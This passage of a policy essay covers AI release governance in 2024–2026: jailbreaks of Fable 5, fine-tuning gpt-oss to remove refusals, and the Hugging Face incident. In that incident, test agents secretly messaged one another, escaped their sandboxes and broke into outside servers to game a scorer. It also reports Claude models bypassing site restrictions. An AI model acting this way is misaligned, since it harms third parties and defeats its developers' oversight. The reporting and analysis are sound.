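| Ask how easily new defenses could work | Models can help defenders find flaws first | The models run on a phone or laptop, so only the spread of images and specialized versions can be limited |
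| State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) concluded that open models added little risk from automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but considerable risk from non-consensual intimate imagery. The paper also applied its risk assessment framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those studies could still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

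The test has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues point out. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risk, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Its answers can also become outdated. The reassuring conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not give attackers an advantage over defenders, and published weights will still be in use if that assumption fails.

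A more serious weakness is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by no more than 10% over what existing open models already make possible. If developers use the full allowance each time, the chance more than doubles after eight releases and is more than ten times as high after 25, even though every developer has followed the rule. The rule also favors whoever releases second, because a model that would otherwise have been alarming adds almost no risk if a rival has just published an equally dangerous one. A regulator could avoid both problems by comparing every release with the risk at a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit, but it would then have to decide how much risk to accept.

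### Training gpt-oss to do harm

OpenAI published gpt-oss, its next open language model after GPT-2, in August 2025. It had postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests, but this is a poor measure of an open model's safety because anyone can remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars.

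Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a better test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI's researchers acted as a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing time and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals almost to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

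The biology training made the altered model very good at answering written questions, though it still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss usually scored highest among open models, by a small margin. That margin would probably have been even smaller if OpenAI had also trained the other models to do harm.

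The hacking training barely made a difference. No version could break into the simulated networks without hints. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and practice at hacking puzzles didn't fix these problems.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that before release, the company asked whether an attacker could push the model to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

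This approach partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's objection that customers can alter an AI model after a regulator has approved it, because the testers examined something close to the most dangerous altered version, not just the version being released. But the testers had only the methods of 2025, and attackers will be able to apply later methods to the same weights. Wallace and colleagues also admit that their training data were limited and their software tools simple. An outside group, SecureBio, helped with some of the biology tests, but OpenAI set the danger level and decided whether to release the model.

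Wallace and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each open release only with the models already available, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's first question addressed absolute risk, because the High level doesn't change when a competitor publishes a model.

### The open models of late 2026

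The leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. These figures leave out unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

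The lag is also longer in hacking. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

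A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what a model can do. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures how far it gets in building a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models 76%. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

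The second test simulated an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. Even so, gpt-oss had failed at much simpler networks a year earlier, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not hinder the testers. The 2024 finding that open models added little to the risk of hacking should be retested.

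The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the best freely available hacking tool improved. Neither score measures how well the models would perform if an attacker retrained them.

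Moonshot's stated aim is a weak standard. The models most capable of hacking are closed, so their makers can watch for misuse and block it. An open model could nearly match them without extending the frontier, and nobody could monitor its users. The frontier also moves every few months.

A form of staged release has returned. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16 and promised the weights for later that month. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on November 4. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reported that the analyst firm RedMonk finds such delays are getting longer, but more for commercial reasons than for safety reviews. The delay could still work as a safety check if the developer looked for misuse and was prepared to cancel the release of the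 weights, though a company that has already announced the date will find it difficult to cancel.

Size limits who can run these models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's top chips, and the best open model that fits on a single chip scores far lower, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). An amateur would probably have to rent the model from a cloud company. The company could then notice misuse, but it may have less reason to look for it than the developer would.

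### Publishing models that could help amateurs make weapons

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organized a letter against restrictions. More than 70 companies signed, according to CBS News, and @IT counted 235 within days. The signatories acknowledged that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just used an open Chinese model to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests.

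Anthropic did not sign. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He doubted that wide access would favor defenders in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defense would take years at best (The Indian Express, *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*). He wanted testing before release to be compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*), but conceded that this would need China's cooperation to be fully effective (The Free Press Journal, *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'*). Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models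 run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* took a third view: the Chinese models did not yet seem capable of much damage, a ban would be unenforceable, and governments should prepare for powerful models without safeguards. The claim about damage may already be out of date for biology. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would help novices make biological weapons. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches the general ability of an Anthropic model from September 2026, so it is probably much more capable than Opus 4 in biology, unless Moonshot removed much more biological knowledge from it than anyone has reported.

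*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after the Opus 4 release, estimated that releasing open models able to help amateurs in this way would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping such models closed and well protected. Most of those deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people according to the essay. Since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, the total must also depend on a higher chance or on much worse pandemics.

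The essay concludes that publishing such models would probably still do more good than harm. Outside researchers can study open models freely, which might help prevent a far larger disaster in which AI systems escape human control. The essay puts the expected toll from that and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, open models would offset a year of deaths if they reduced the larger danger by one part in 16,000. An increase of the same size would double the harm, and no one can measure an effect that small. The essay acknowledges that open models could also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

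One commenter on the essay observed that safety researchers mostly use small open models, and suggested that companies could preserve most of the research benefit by continuing to publish those while holding back the largest. The essay's author expected larger models to become more useful to researchers. The author also asks developers of open models to filter out virology data, guessing that this might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. Wallace and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well on biology as a comparable one without that reduction, though a more thorough filter might do better.

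The essay presents checks outside the model as more promising, especially checks by companies that make DNA to order. It argues that these companies could remove most of the risk from amateurs by screening every order and verifying every customer. Such checks would also protect against misuse of models that are already public.

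## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and the recall of Claude Fable

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, so it can choose who uses a model and withdraw it later. In April 2026, it gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. In June, it released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, but took it offline three days later because of a government order. The company and the government disagreed about how much the safeguards had to withstand.

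### Safety levels borrowed from biology

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped precautions into numbered AI Safety Levels that became stricter as the company's models became more dangerous. The levels were loosely modeled on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to move up a level and strengthen its defenses against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

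A biologist can look up the recommended biosafety level for a known microbe in a US government manual. Anthropic wrote its own safety levels, chose the tests and judged the results, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had left the fourth level and everything above it largely undefined. Biosafety levels also apply only to contained use, so meeting the level required to study a deadly virus doesn't entitle a laboratory to release it to the public. Anthropic's levels, by contrast, set the conditions for releasing the model to the public.

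Anthropic first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, but said it had not determined whether the model needed it. Under the policy, a model had to move up if the company couldn't show that it was well below the danger threshold. Opus 4 had done well enough on tests that Anthropic could no longer rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education make weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Doubt therefore led to stronger protection, as the precautionary principle would suggest, but it didn't keep the model off the market, whereas doubt about a new drug would have.

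The third level required more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model's large weights. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges about weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole category of harmful help. Anthropic stated that the third level did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks.

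### What the February 2026 revision removed

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. People understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. On February 24, 2026, the company published a third version without that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes other changes. Anthropic no longer sets out safeguards for levels beyond the next one, and protecting model weights against theft by governments became an industry-wide recommendation. The policy also dropped its references to hacking, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment, but kept the third level's protections.

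Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Second, the US government had shown little interest in AI safety rules. Third, some of the strictest measures might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The company also feared that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

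To make up for the lost commitments, Anthropic promised a public assessment of its models' overall risk every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. The risk assessments require outside review only in narrow circumstances. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They point out that the old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

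That is a fair defense of the company's honesty, but it also shows how little a self-imposed safety bar can guarantee. When USDA lowered its bar for gene-edited crops, a court threw out the change because the agency had not justified it. Anthropic needed nobody's approval to change its own policy, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

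### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, six weeks after the February revision weakened its formal commitments, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Despite the model's commercial value, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its capabilities had grown so much. The revised policy no longer mentioned hacking, so Anthropic appears to have made a new judgment rather than applied a written rule.

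Anthropic instead gave the model to organizations that could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers with similar tools found them. The program was called Project Glasswing, and its first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Like GPT-2, Mythos was released in stages, but Anthropic started by giving the strong model to a few users rather than a weaker one to everyone, as OpenAI had done.

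Anthropic also had trouble keeping access limited. In April, outsiders reached the restricted model using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the program grew from 12 partners to about 50, after which the government approved a further 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the new members, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Anthropic could revoke access, which Meta could not do with the leaked LLaMA weights, but the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic before Fable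 existed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos's hacking ability and distinguished finding a flaw in software from building a working attack that uses it. Epoch combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, mostly of building attacks, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos, or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

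The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, so the organizations might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. This mattered in June because the complaint against Fable was mostly about finding flaws.

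### The safeguards on Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its hacking safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the public with the safeguards on. When a user asked Fable about hacking, biology or chemistry, classifiers usually passed the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and conceded that many of these requests would be harmless. If one session in 1,000 was malicious and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the sessions they interrupted would have been innocent.

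Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack the safeguards before release and offered rewards for successful jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner tried direct requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. The British government's AI Security Institute, however, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in brief testing. Anthropic disclosed this and wrote that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers, and it began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days to help catch them.

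A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the launch, and that the government had not objected. An AI hacker claimed within days to have jailbroken Fable 5, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

### The directive of June 12

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the key jailbreak. They got Fable to give security information that its safeguards should have withheld, and Amazon told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or because the White House had asked. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent,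 and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those of other companies.

The two sides describe Friday differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

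At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under export law, giving a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

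According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Export controls were an odd choice because they barred a Canadian hospital from using Fable but not an American criminal. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written those powers for online services, and courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech.

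### What the Amazon report showed

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published later that month, gave a fuller account. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its small and inexpensive Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

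If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but it fits Epoch's finding that older models were already good at spotting flaws, and security specialists outside the company agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the government, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, since the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day.

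About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took a tool away from defenders while Chinese models were improving. Several signatories worked for companies such as Google and Nvidia, which have an interest in light regulation of AI. But others could easily check the signatories' claim about the models' abilities, because the comparison models were on sale and Kimi's weights were public.

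The government had a case even without showing that this jailbreak was catastrophic. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, so only the safeguards made Fable acceptable. Amazon's researchers got past part of those safeguards within three days of the launch. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks argued that anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

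The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited by Tom's Hardware. An Anthropic spokesperson said nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If that suspicion drove the decision, the evidence about Fable's safeguards was only partly relevant, and Anthropic had no chance to respond to the government's actual concern.

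### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On June 26 the government let the company restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of American organizations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

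Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it said, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought much better of the original safeguards than the order implied. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless requests in ordinary programming, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris was apparently wrong to predict that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, but right that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

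The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and said it would dedicate staff and computing power to joint testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The draft asks four questions:

| Question | What would make a jailbreak more serious |
|---|---|
| How much does it add to existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
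| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | The same technique works for many tasks |
| How much work does an attacker need to do? | It succeeds on the first or second try |
| How easily can someone learn it? | Instructions are already online |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two questions. It would probably score high on the other two, because it was simple and newspapers soon described it. The outline Anthropic published in June doesn't say how to combine the scores, so the government and the company could use the same four questions and still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Adding the scores would make it look moderately serious, while multiplying them would make it look trivial, since an easy route to almost no new ability does little harm.

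Fable and Mythos returned as separate versions for different groups of users. Anthropic had said at the June launch that it planned to let cybersecurity organizations apply for Mythos 5 and to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release.

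OpenAI complied on June 26 and gave about 20 companies access. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected them to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and as below the "critical" danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI said that such government control of access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

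After further tests by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities impressive. A source told Axios that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that the June executive order rules out compulsory licensing.

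Both companies had reason to doubt that the choice was theirs. Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable and received an export order within hours, and OpenAI got its request two weeks later. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House AI adviser, described the result as an involuntary licensing system whose requirements were unknown even to the officials running it. The essay considers the security fears legitimate. It predicted that officials would keep refusing general release until they had a safety standard, which was too pessimistic, because both models reached the public within two weeks without a published one. That was good for the companies, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about unknown requirements. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have looked up which tests its model had to pass, whereas a crop developer who petitions USDA at least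 knows what it must show.

### What safeguards must withstand

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails on Fable that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model could meet that demand. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything new. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models would also fail that standard, and they stayed on sale throughout.

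The demand is so hard to meet because even a small failure rate adds up over many attempts. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company notices and closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Monitoring therefore matters as much as the filter, and testing the filter alone will make the whole system look weaker than it is. But an attacker who opens many accounts can regain some of the lost attempts.

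Anthropic proposed a different standard, saying its layers of defense made the risk from Fable comparable to that of models already in use. This marginal-risk test is more practical because a developer can run the same request through a rival's model, as Anthropic did. But comparing one jailbreak with what other models will do doesn't compare the models' overall risk, which depends on how often their safeguards fail and how much harm the models could do when that happens. If the model behind Fable could do ten times as much harm as an older one, its safeguards would have to fail only a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. The Amazon report exposed only routine abilities, so it provides little evidence about the worst failures. The British institute's progress toward a universal jailbreak is more worrying because a finished one could have given users access to the abilities that made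 Anthropic withhold Mythos.

Sacks publicly demanded that Anthropic fix a known jailbreak or take the model down until it had, which is a narrower demand than perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Product recalls often work this way, and Anthropic did produce a fix in less than three weeks. But a recall normally depends on how dangerous the defect is. Sacks's rule would treat a trivial jailbreak like a catastrophic one unless people first agreed on how to measure severity, and ninety minutes was too little time to do that.

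One official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its own defenses were ready. This is another reason for holding models back, and it doesn't depend on jailbreaks. It supports a delay of some months while defenders repair their software, which was also the purpose of Project Glasswing. The delay couldn't last long, because open models are only months behind.

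The government lifted its controls even though Anthropic still maintained that some jailbreaks would get through. So whatever standard Fable met on June 30, it wasn't resistance to every jailbreak. Anthropic had said from the start that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a clear and transparent process. The two sides were therefore closer on whether an authority should have that power than on what it should demand, and the settlement left that second question to the unfinished rating system for jailbreaks.

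## Harm before release in the Hugging Face incident

In June 2026, the US government and the AI companies argued about who could use a finished model. The next month, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was still testing them. A research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release carried out most of the break-in, so even the strictest check before public release would not have applied to it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, after government testing and in the middle of the incident.

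### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of a model that can run commands and work unsupervised. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and pass its task by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

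Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave each other messages, then used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The evaluation group METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joining the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to a summary of the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

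The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to pass the test, not to hurt Hugging Face. Within hours they had found a way to get the flags by cheating. But some had read the test's published description and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Many agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on anyway, though some refused to take part.

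According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys to internal systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized software change that had shipped to users. On July 19, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The damage was small for such a deep break-in, partly because the agents were after information about a test. An attacker with the same access and worse aims might have tampered with software that other companies rely on.

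### What METR and OpenAI each established

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. They had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents made mistakes. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR reports that no unexplained removal affected its conclusions. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's response. Outside evidence therefore covers how many agents took part and why, but much of the account of the damage and the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

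By OpenAI's own account, it had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5 responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the service that supplied the agents with software. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Hugging Face detected the attack, cut it off and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

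### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had this problem too. After reviewing its own transcripts in July, it reported three earlier incidents, the first in April, in tests that also ran without its usual safeguards against misuse. On October 9 it reported a larger group of milder cases, from both evaluations and ordinary internal use. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* lists cases in which Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms or bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

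Most of the incidents began when a model met an obstacle and worked around it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation on that server. While a company researcher was using Mythos 5, the model queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. Claude Haiku 4.5, practicing on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the department called the two-month delay before Anthropic found and reported it "unacceptable".

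Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Other developers may have had no such failures, not looked for them, or not disclosed them.

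### California's lawsuit

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to KQED, developers must report a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances when he sued OpenAI on November 16.

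Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also called it one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The 80 are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not confirmed attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After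 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's own timeline supports much of Bonta's argument. By July 5 the company had evidence that agents could defeat its containment, so another escape was easy to foresee. An attack on an outside company, organized by hundreds of agents, would have been harder to predict. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 response did not understand the significance of the message board, but a team inside the company had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI also argues that every major lab has the same problem, but even if that is true, the danger was no harder to foresee.

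The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Even if each of the roughly 17,600 agent actions that Hugging Face recovered counted as a violation, each defendant would owe about $44 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta also wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter much more but would still come only after the break-in.

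### How biology regulates work inside the laboratory

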